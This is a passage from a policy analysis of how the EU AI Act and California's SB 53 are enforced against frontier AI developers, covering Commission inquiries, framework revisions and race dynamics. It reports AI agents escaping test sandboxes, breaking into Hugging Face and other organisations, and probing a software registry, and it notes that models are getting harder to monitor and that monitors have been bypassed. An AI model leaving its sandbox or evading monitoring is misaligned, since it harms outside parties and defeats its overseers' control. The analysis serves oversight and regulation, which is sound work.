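Officials became blunter in September. After more reports about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thought it was new for the Commission to publicly mention a recall in connection with particular incidents.

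The Commission has focused on OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and on an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests covered, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

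The Commission has since asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessments and safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Reports of these requests name only OpenAI and Anthropic, although Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a test.

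On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. By 6 December, the Commission had not announced an investigation.

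### Models in testing or used only inside a company

The Act does not apply to the research, testing and development of a model before its provider places it on the market. Anyone bringing a case against OpenAI or Anthropic will have to address this exemption, because both companies' incidents happened during tests. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers the incidents.

The Commission told Soares that the duty to manage systemic risk applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main pre-training run. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code supports the Commission's broad view, because much of the work it requires happens before release. The duty to notify the Commission of a model still in development also suggests that the Act covers models before they go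 on sale.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed Soares to the opposite reading. The Act is product legislation, and most of its duties arise when a product is placed on the market. He said there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing. In particular, the power to withdraw or recall a model has little effect if the company has never offered that model in Europe.

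The exemption for pre-market research may cover only one of the two models behind OpenAI's agents. One was unreleased, but the other belonged to the GPT-5.6 family, which OpenAI had begun giving to selected partners in June. If any version of GPT-5.6 was already available in the EU, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that its testing of that model was pre-market research. According to Cornelißen, Regnier declined to discuss which versions were available in the EU.

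The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase describes a planned trial outside the laboratory better than an unintended escape. OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct in July because the power to fine took effect later, even though the duty already applied.

If the narrow reading prevails, the Act will do the least about the models that may be most dangerous. Developers often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them to customers, sometimes with fewer safeguards. SB 53 at least requires frameworks to cover risks from internal use. EU regulators can use the current cases to find out whether they can require the same under the Act, which is otherwise more demanding than SB 53.

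### What the AI Office knows and what the public can see

The EU's incident reporting worked better than California's after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI notified the AI Office, whereas California's emergency agency concluded that the company did not have to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

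In an earlier incident, in May 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and used RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers made this public in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had never filed a formal incident report. The company had also not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into a message board.

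It is less clear than the headlines implied whether OpenAI broke the law. The Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but is vague about how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI seems to have interpreted the duty narrowly, which is what a company that did not fear a fine might do. The Commission could settle the question for all providers by publishing a clear threshold, or by bringing a case and letting a court decide.

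The AI Office would not necessarily have told the public about either incident. Under the code, companies send their full frameworks, model reports and incident reports to the Office, and publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. The Office also keeps complaints and whistleblower reports confidential. Mistral, for example, has signed the code but had not published a framework by June 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has sent one to the Office or has no model that counts as a systemic risk.

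There are good reasons to keep security measures and dangerous test results secret. But when enforcement dialogues and reports are secret too, other companies cannot learn from the dialogues, and investors and customers cannot react to the reports. Outsiders can judge whether the Office is doing its job only when journalists ask the right question.

### Standards and staff

The AI Office also depends heavily on what providers tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk's newsletter, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Companies report their own test results and their own computing use, which largely determines whether a model counts as a systemic risk. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to verify both.

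The code also lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, much like the frameworks in which Stelling and colleagues found so many vague thresholds. But the AI Office can reject a threshold as too weak, because the Act itself requires companies to reduce systemic risk. To win in court, however, the Office would have to show what an adequate threshold looks like, and experts do not agree on one.

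That takes more specialists than the Office has. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the Office employed 145 people across six teams, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for the Office's new enforcement tasks, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the group that graded the companies' frameworks, said the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Inspectors in Gujarat did more good when they chose the plants most likely to be in serious breach, which supports this approach.

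A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Office to systemic risks and carry out evaluations for it. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has sufficient legal powers but needs more political backing, money and expertise to use them.

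### Later deadlines for older models

A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 generally has until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. The three models that first appeared without a system card in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, were all released before 2 August 2025. The AI Office therefore could not have acted on those lapses even with its full powers in place.

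This gap matters less each month, because frontier developers replace their leading models quickly. But someone has to decide when an update becomes a new model. If the Act applies to a model from its main pre-training run to its retirement, as the Commission believes, a company could argue that a 2026 release built on an older pre-training run is still the older model. A dispute like the one over Google's Deep Think could decide whether a company had any enforceable duties. WSGR advises providers to determine which of their models are already subject to the rules and record why.

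### Pressure from Washington

Most of the leading providers are American, and President Trump treats EU fines on them as an attack on the United States. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate law on digital markets, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Amid this criticism, and shortly before the Commission's AI powers took effect, researchers and campaigners urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve", Tech Policy Press reports.

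In the deterrence model, a threat of this kind lowers *p*, because a company may doubt that the Commission will impose a fine that could provoke tariffs on European cars or wine. There is no direct evidence that the threat has delayed an AI case. The Commission fined Google despite earlier criticism, and it sent its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic within months of gaining its powers. The White House would also find it harder to portray an investigation of OpenAI as hostile to American business, because California is suing the company over the same attack.

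The politics may also be shifting. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported that EU leaders hoped for more cooperation on AI after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. But Trump still controls trade policy, so the risk of retaliation remains.

### The case for a cooperative start

The AI Office says dialogue is still its "first tool of choice" for checking compliance. It will use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. It argues that most relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it, and that talks can clarify what the rules require and help companies improve. This approach is practical for a small regulator because companies know far more about their models than officials do, and they will probably explain a problem more freely before lawyers prepare a defence. It would also be unfair to fine a company for misreading a duty that experts still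 interpret differently.

Before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, Touzet warned that its conduct in the first six months would probably shape enforcement long afterwards. Research on pollution gives her some support, since a penalty against one factory also improved compliance at others. Private talks with one AI company give its rivals no similar reason to comply. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, wrote in an article quoted by Soares that information requests "on their own are not enough".

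The Commission has moved at a similar pace before. The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest online platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first case, against X, within months. Christoph reports that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. The Commission did not fine X until December 2025. If an AI case took as long, OpenAI would hear the result around the end of 2028, by which time it will probably have retired the models that attacked Hugging Face.

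A cooperative approach can still work if companies believe the alternative is worse, as nuclear operators did when their industry body could report them to the government. The AI Office showed in October that it would replace a voluntary exchange with a legal demand when the answers were inadequate, but it has not yet shown that it will go beyond requesting information.

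## Do developers meet commitments more closely where a duty can be enforced?

Frontier developers publish more about safety where a law requires it, and they time their documents to the law's deadlines. The evidence that enforceable duties strengthen their commitments is much weaker, and some evidence suggests the opposite. Nobody has yet shown that such duties have reduced the risk from any model.

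The evidence is thin because enforcement is so new. The two largest datasets on developers' documents and practices end in June and July 2026, before the European Commission gained the power to impose fines. They therefore can't show whether compliance improved after that change, which would be the cleanest test available. Researchers can still compare companies before and after SB 53, a single company's binding and voluntary documents, and companies under different rules. These rules were not assigned at random, unlike the auditors in Duflo and colleagues' study in Gujarat, so any differences could have other explanations.

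### Publishing on time

Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect. It was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI issued a new version of its framework on 30 December, with a title that echoed the law's wording. The Future of Life Institute observed in its Summer 2026 index that five developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

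This timing is good evidence that the laws prompted the documents. But all five companies had published frameworks before any law required them, so the deadlines mostly led companies that were already publishing to publish more. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026. None of the four is American, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether SB 53 covers them.

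SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of release. The table compares the three lapses of 2025 with three releases from February 2026 that Gallagher discusses.

| Model | Released | Days until a report on its testing and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | About 21 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No report |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 2025 | No report at release |
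| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0 |
| Google, updated Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 7, if the Gemini 3.1 Pro report covers it |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0 |

The 2026 releases look better, but they come from two companies in one month and drew attention because a watchdog group suspected breaches. Showing that SB 53 made companies more punctual would require knowing what share of each year's new models had a report on the day of release.

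A report published promptly can also reveal a shortfall without fixing it. At the start of its GPT-5.3-Codex report, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29, according to Gallagher, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework. Anyone who wants to challenge the company can at least cite that admission.

### Changes to frameworks before and after SB 53

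The most detailed before-and-after evidence comes from a September 2026 study by Zhu. Companies often revise their safety frameworks, and most publish a changelog, blog post or other account of what they changed. Zhu asked how much of the change a reader could learn from that account alone.

Zhu collected 43 framework files from the twelve developers that had published a safety framework. Seven of these developers had issued more than one numbered or dated version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions, and counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope or threshold, who has to act, how firmly the company is bound, what it will disclose, or what follows from a test result.

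Zhu sorted the material changes by how well the company had identified them. Meta wrote in its changelog that its rule for models at the "high" risk level had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and Zhu counted this as announced. Google DeepMind removed the figure of twice the 2020–2024 rate from a threshold for AI progress but told readers only that it had "sharpened" its definitions, which Zhu counted as partly announced. OpenAI turned a commitment to give outside researchers and governments access for testing into a discretionary clause, and Zhu counted this as silent because none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned it.

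The "silent revision rate" has a strict and a lenient form. If *M* is the number of material changes, *S* the number of silent ones and *P* the number partly announced, then:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) ÷ *M*

lenient rate = *S* ÷ *M*

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64% (252 of 392). The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30%. The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision.

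Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, a third of which were Meta's. If these are counted as material changes, that share falls to about 48%.

Companies were also less clear about changes that weakened their commitments than about changes that strengthened them. They failed to fully identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies that weakened a commitment apparently tended to mention the general area without explaining what they had changed.

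The next table divides the eight revisions at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect.

| Revision | New version published | Material changes | Strict silent revision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% |
| **Total before SB 53** | | **153** | **60%** |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% |
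| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 21 | 86% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% |
| **Total after SB 53** | | **239** | **67%** |

The strict rate rose from 60% (92 of 153) to 67% (160 of 239), whereas it should have fallen if SB 53 had made companies more open about their revisions. This is not evidence that the law made matters worse. Even if every change were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The real uncertainty is greater because the same people write the whole changelog for a revision, so the changes within it are not independent. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear on both sides of the date, and their rates moved in opposite directions.

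The comparison also leaves out five Anthropic revisions, four of them from 2026, because the company published them as redlines, with every edit marked. Each would score zero. The one Zhu traced contained only five material changes. If the others were similar, including all five would narrow the gap to about 58% before the law and 62% after.

A more basic problem is that SB 53 does not require companies to identify each material change, which is what Zhu measured. SB 53 requires a company that changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification, and the EU code requires signatories to explain how and why theirs changed. A general explanation can satisfy both rules without listing the individual changes. Anthropic's account of its February revision ran to about 14,000 words but did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes. Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies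 to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

Language models also did much of the coding. One of Anthropic's Claude models made the first pass, and further Claude runs checked it. Zhu settled the disputed cases, but no second person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models mostly agreed with Zhu about which changes were material, but their agreement about how well companies had announced them fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Successive rechecks cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but moved the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, so the strict figure is more dependable.

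### Rules that a company can rewrite

Two of the revisions in Zhu's data suggest how a legal duty can lead a developer to weaken a promise. In August 2025 xAI committed not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

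No authority could penalise xAI for that release in 2025, but under SB 53 a similar release could cost it up to $1 million. On 30 June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general criterion for acceptable risk, one of 44 material changes in that version. Zhu found no changelog or other explanation for the changes. If xAI uses this document to comply with SB 53, as its title suggests, it had 30 days to publish a justification. Unless it published one that Zhu did not find, it appears to have breached one of the law's simplest duties.

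Microsoft made a smaller change and disclosed it more openly. It had committed to discussing improvements to its framework every six months, and in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. In its changelog, Microsoft described the change as aligning with "regulatory obligations", and twelve months is the longest interval the EU code allows between reviews.

Zhu also found nine cases in which a company replaced a framework without changing its version number, all from before SB 53. Most of these edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta used one to drop models that merely matched the existing frontier from its framework's scope. The lack of later cases is mildly encouraging, but such replacements were never common, and the study covers only about eight months of 2026.

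### One company, two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each now have both a framework for legal compliance and an older safety policy. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its Frontier Compliance Framework would cover compliance with SB 53 and other rules, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still calls the policy "our voluntary framework".

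OpenAI made a similar division on 28 May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it prepares for the EU code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

| Subject | Document written for SB 53 | Older safety policy |
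|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: dangerous models | Risk tiers with no binding safeguards attached, by Gallagher's account | Keep at least the current safeguards for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic: outside checks | Independent review of security controls | Yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures |
| Anthropic: regular reporting | Changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
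| OpenAI: dangerous models | No release while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels | Extra safeguards at the "High" level, and a halt to development at "Critical" |
| OpenAI: outside experts | The company "may" ask for their input | Third-party evaluation at the company's discretion |

Most of the firmer promises are in the older policies. Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy, and one of Zhu's comparisons supports her. Until February 2026, the voluntary policy described plans for security audits in some detail, including independent checks on threat models and tests by leading experts. The nearest equivalent is now in the compliance framework, where Anthropic writes only that its controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

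The compliance documents do, however, cover a wider range of risks than the voluntary policies. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new voluntary policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations. Anthropic's compliance framework covers all of these. OpenAI's governance framework addresses four kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation, while its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability. OpenAI has yet to define tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". The laws seem to have done more to expand the list of risks companies discuss than to change what companies must do about them.

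The division matters for disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the Midas Project relied on the Preparedness Framework. A similar complaint about a new model would now have to rely mainly on the governance framework, which lets OpenAI decide what level of risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues had already pointed out that it was legally unclear what would violate a company's own framework. SB 53 still covers the older policies in part, because it also prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so California could act if OpenAI or Anthropic falsely claimed to be following one.

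OpenAI's governance framework contains at least one sentence that an outsider could test. In a list of security measures, the company writes, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default," meaning that models run in isolated environments with limited access to outside networks. Since the break-in at Hugging Face came within weeks, the sentence might support a case under SB 53. OpenAI could reply that it did isolate the models but the isolation failed, or that the sentence appears under "insider threats" and concerns its staff.

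These pairs of documents suggest that companies consider enforceability when drafting them. Companies would have less reason to keep their firmest promises out of the document that could trigger a $1 million fine if they didn't care about the fine or the publicity around it. There are also more ordinary explanations. Lawyers habitually draft compliance documents cautiously, and Anthropic issued five versions of its voluntary policy in 2026, each of which might have needed a formal justification under SB 53.

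Making Anthropic's promise to pause legally enforceable would probably not have kept the company from dropping it. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensured such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later it dropped the pause promise openly and explained why at length. SB 53 would have required little more than this even if the promise had been in the binding framework.

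A voluntary promise may still affect what a company does. Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, were at first rather negative about Anthropic's new policy but came to see it more favourably. They point out that the company did not lower any existing safeguard and that its new risk reports cover some models used only inside the company. These reports resemble what SB 53 and the EU code already require Anthropic to give regulators. Part of its voluntary disclosure may therefore be a by-product of legal duties, since a company that has to write an assessment for regulators can publish a version of it with little extra work.

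### Companies that signed the EU code

The Future of Life Institute's two most recent indexes allow a comparison between companies that signed the EU code and companies that did not. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The institute stopped gathering evidence on 8 November 2025 for the earlier index and on 3 June 2026 for the later one.

| Company | Position on the EU code | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score |
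|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Mistral | Signed | Not graded | 0.33 |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Meta | Refused | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Had not signed by December 2025 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Had not signed by December 2025 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | Had not signed by December 2025 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

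The four full signatories averaged 1.82 in summer 2026, above Meta's 1.32, but signing probably did not cause the difference. Mistral also signed and came last, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already taken the top three places in summer 2025, before the EU's duties applied. Careful companies may also have less to change when they sign, because they already do much of what the code requires.

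Changes over time are a better guide because they account for each company's starting point. The grades of the three signatories that the institute assessed twice hardly changed. Meta, the one major developer that publicly refused to sign, was the only company whose grade improved. Meta answered the institute's survey only for the second of these editions, and xAI only for the first, which may partly explain the changes in both companies' grades. The institute also added two indicators and replaced some of its judges between the editions.

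Meta and OpenAI have the same legal duties under the AI Act, so comparing them shows more about signing than about enforcement. The Commission also could not fine either company when the institute collected its evidence.

### Binding rules in China

China offers a rougher comparison between legal systems. The Future of Life Institute reported in its Winter 2025 index that domestic rules gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western companies on some indicators. China required companies to label AI-generated content and report incidents, and it had voluntary national standards for managing AI risks. Reviewers praised several practices that followed from these rules.

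Chinese companies' ratings fit the enforcement explanation in one respect, because the companies earned credit for what their government required and did little of what it left voluntary. In the summer edition, the institute attributed the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership on safety. Reviewers described relying entirely on the government as "complete passivity" about the dangers of highly advanced AI.

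Yet all three scored well below the leading American companies, which faced fewer binding rules in 2025. Labelling and incident reporting are only a small part of the index, so a company can follow both rules and still get a poor grade. The finding may also be partly circular, because the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law to help them interpret the evidence, and some may have given companies credit for a rule without proof that they obeyed it. Chinese companies publish less about safety, which makes such proof harder to find.

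Mistral, the only European developer in the summer index, had the lowest score, although the EU has the most demanding rules on frontier safety. This fits poorly with any simple theory that strict laws make companies careful. However, the Commission had no power to fine Mistral at the time, and Mistral may have had no model advanced enough to trigger the EU's duties on severe risk.

### Other changes at the same time

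Legislators are more likely to pass a law if companies already do what it requires, as CSIS found across US states. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. Companies would largely comply with such a law even if they didn't fear a fine, so a good compliance record under SB 53 is weak evidence that enforcement works.

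The EU's duties, SB 53, the federal action against Anthropic and then the EU's power to fine also all arrived within about a year. OpenAI wrote a single framework for California and the EU, so nobody can credit it to either law alone. It published the framework nearly five months after SB 53 took effect but two months before the Commission could impose fines, which suggests that the European deadline may have mattered at least as much as SB 53.

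Models also became more capable during this period, and old promises became harder to keep. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy and led the work on version 3.0, as saying that the earlier policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky does not believe that this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But a fine for breaking the policy would presumably have added to the pressure, because a developer can avoid a demanding duty by deciding that its model is not dangerous enough to trigger it.

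Growing capability could also hide a real benefit of the law. If companies were going to weaken their promises in 2026 anyway, a law that made them do so more slowly would appear to have had no effect. In Zhu's data, weakening changes fell from 78% to 72% of all material changes to existing commitments after SB 53 took effect. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance, but it is as consistent with a modest benefit as with none.

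### Testing and actual risk

Conduct is much harder to compare than documents. The closest thing to a before-and-after measure of conduct is the institute's grade for risk assessment, which covers the tests companies carry out rather than those they promise. Between the two editions, Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades fell from B to C+, Google DeepMind's stayed at C+, Meta's rose from D to D+, and xAI's fell from D to D−. Over the same months, Anthropic's grade for its safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−, and Meta's from D+ to C−.

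Testing may not have become worse in absolute terms, because reviewers may reasonably expect more evidence about a more dangerous model. But the grades give no sign that SB 53 improved testing in its first five months, and Anthropic's results show that a company can improve its documents while its testing gets a lower grade. The institute also relies mainly on what companies disclose, so its grades measure what they do only indirectly.

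SB 53 provides little evidence on this question. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, and Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) both fault the law for leaving compliance unverified. A company could therefore have a clean record either because it followed its framework or because nobody checked.

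The attack on Hugging Face also leaves the question open. It happened while SB 53 was in force, so the law did not prevent every serious failure. To judge whether such failures have become rarer, researchers would need to know how often developers lost control of their agents before 2026, and even OpenAI's total became known only because California investigated.

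## Which safety gaps would remain if the rules were enforced?

Even if regulators caught and punished every breach of the existing rules, developers would still face safety problems that nobody knows how to solve, and they would still miss failures in their own systems. They would also keep racing, because SB 53 and the EU code do not limit how fast a company may develop more capable models.

### Three causes of gaps

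Enforcement works directly on safety gaps that a company could close today but chooses not to. Any frontier developer can publish a system card, but OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one because it decided the model did not need it. A penalty would have given OpenAI more reason to publish one.

No penalty can make a company solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (The Next Web, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought the company was trying its best but was not clearly on track. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher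 resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

A regulator can still act on an unsolved problem by forbidding companies to build or release certain models until somebody solves it. Companies can comply by waiting, even if they don't know how to solve the problem. A regulator can also require companies to work on it. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superhuman AI, and it dissolved the team in May 2024. A binding pledge could have secured the computing power, but it could not have guaranteed a solution.

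Developers also miss failures that an outsider can find. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and a similar one, in which British and American government testers found ways around unreleased safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies used those findings to strengthen the safeguards. A fine doesn't directly fix a flaw the company doesn't know about, although it gives the company a reason to look.

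Some failures go unnoticed because a developer skipped work it could have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. Better monitoring might have caught the agents sooner. If OpenAI could have built that monitoring earlier but thought it too expensive, enforcement could have helped. If nobody knew how to build it, a penalty would only have punished OpenAI for bad luck. A regulator would need considerable expertise to tell which was the case.

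### Why no company wants to slow down alone

Developers often say they cannot slow down because a less careful rival would overtake them. A game with two companies shows when that reasoning holds.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two companies each choose to develop safely or unsafely in every round. If both are safe, each earns 1 point. If both are unsafe, each earns 2. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. A company therefore always earns more in a given round by developing unsafely. However, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) explains that in the same game, unsafe choices add up to a risk of disaster at the end, which wipes out everything the company has earned.

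The race lasts nine rounds on average, and companies that tie split a prize of 100 points. Two careful companies expect 50 + (9 × 1) = 59 points each, while two careless ones expect 50 + (9 × 2) = 68 points each if they avoid disaster. Both are therefore better off being careful if the risk of disaster from constant unsafe development exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13%.

The table gives one company's expected points, assuming that risk is 30% and that a company that is careless throughout beats a careful rival to the whole prize.

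| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 59.0 | 5.4 |
| **Company is careless** | 85.1 | 47.6 |

Each company does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. So both are careless and get 47.6 points each, although they would have had 59 each if both had been careful. Neither can fix this alone, because a company that becomes careful while its rival stays careless falls to 5.4 points.

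If a common rule gives careless development an expected penalty of more than about 42 points, each company does better to be careful whatever its rival does. A penalty between 26 and 42 points works only if each company expects the other to comply. Secret enforcement is therefore less effective, because a company that can't see its rivals complying has more reason to suspect they aren't.

So competition partly supports the enforcement explanation, because it makes carelessness profitable only while no authority binds all the developers. Some leaders of AI companies seem to agree. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Nolan reported that OpenAI's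 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favoured binding rules as well as voluntary steps.

A rule helps less if it doesn't cover one of the companies. California and the EU, for example, have little power over a Chinese developer that does no business there. Suppose the penalty is high enough to make the covered company careful, but the other stays careless. The covered company can then expect 5.4 points and its rival 85.1. The public still benefits somewhat, because the chance that at least one company has a disaster falls from 51% to 30% if the two risks are independent. But a government may not keep a rule for long if it seems to help a foreign competitor win.

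This matters less the further behind the outsider is. A company that is years behind can't overtake the leader just because the leader spends another month on testing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead.

Enforcing rules that don't reduce the incentive to speed up would also leave laboratories racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that each choose how much effort to put into research. In its calibration, three competing laboratories get through the takeoff period, the phase of fastest AI progress, in 18 months. A rule that set the same research share for all three would extend this to 69 months, while restraint by one laboratory would extend it much less. The paper concludes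 that the White House accord's audits may reduce risk by increasing safety work but will not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from speeding up. The same reasoning applies to SB 53. The month figures are rough because they depend on the calibration, and the model leaves out what laboratories earn from customers.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* offers a more hopeful view of voluntary restraint. In its model, a disaster ends both companies' profits, so each has more reason to avoid one than in the table above. Two equally advanced companies both pause when their AI systems are only slightly more capable than safety research can handle. Once that gap passes a certain point, they race, presumably because each further step in the model adds less risk than the last. If real companies behave this way, voluntary restraint would fail when the public needs it most, with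 AI systems furthest ahead of safety research.

### Culture and leadership

Anthropic and OpenAI face the same laws and compete for the same customers, so differences between them should reveal something about culture. Coxon can compare them because he worked on training models at both. He wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible. He concluded that neither company was acting responsibly.

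On this account, the two companies have different cultures but behave in much the same way, which suggests that competition matters more than culture. However, Coxon spent only four months at Anthropic and told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried that racing would eventually force it to cut corners. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had no obvious financial motive for the criticism.

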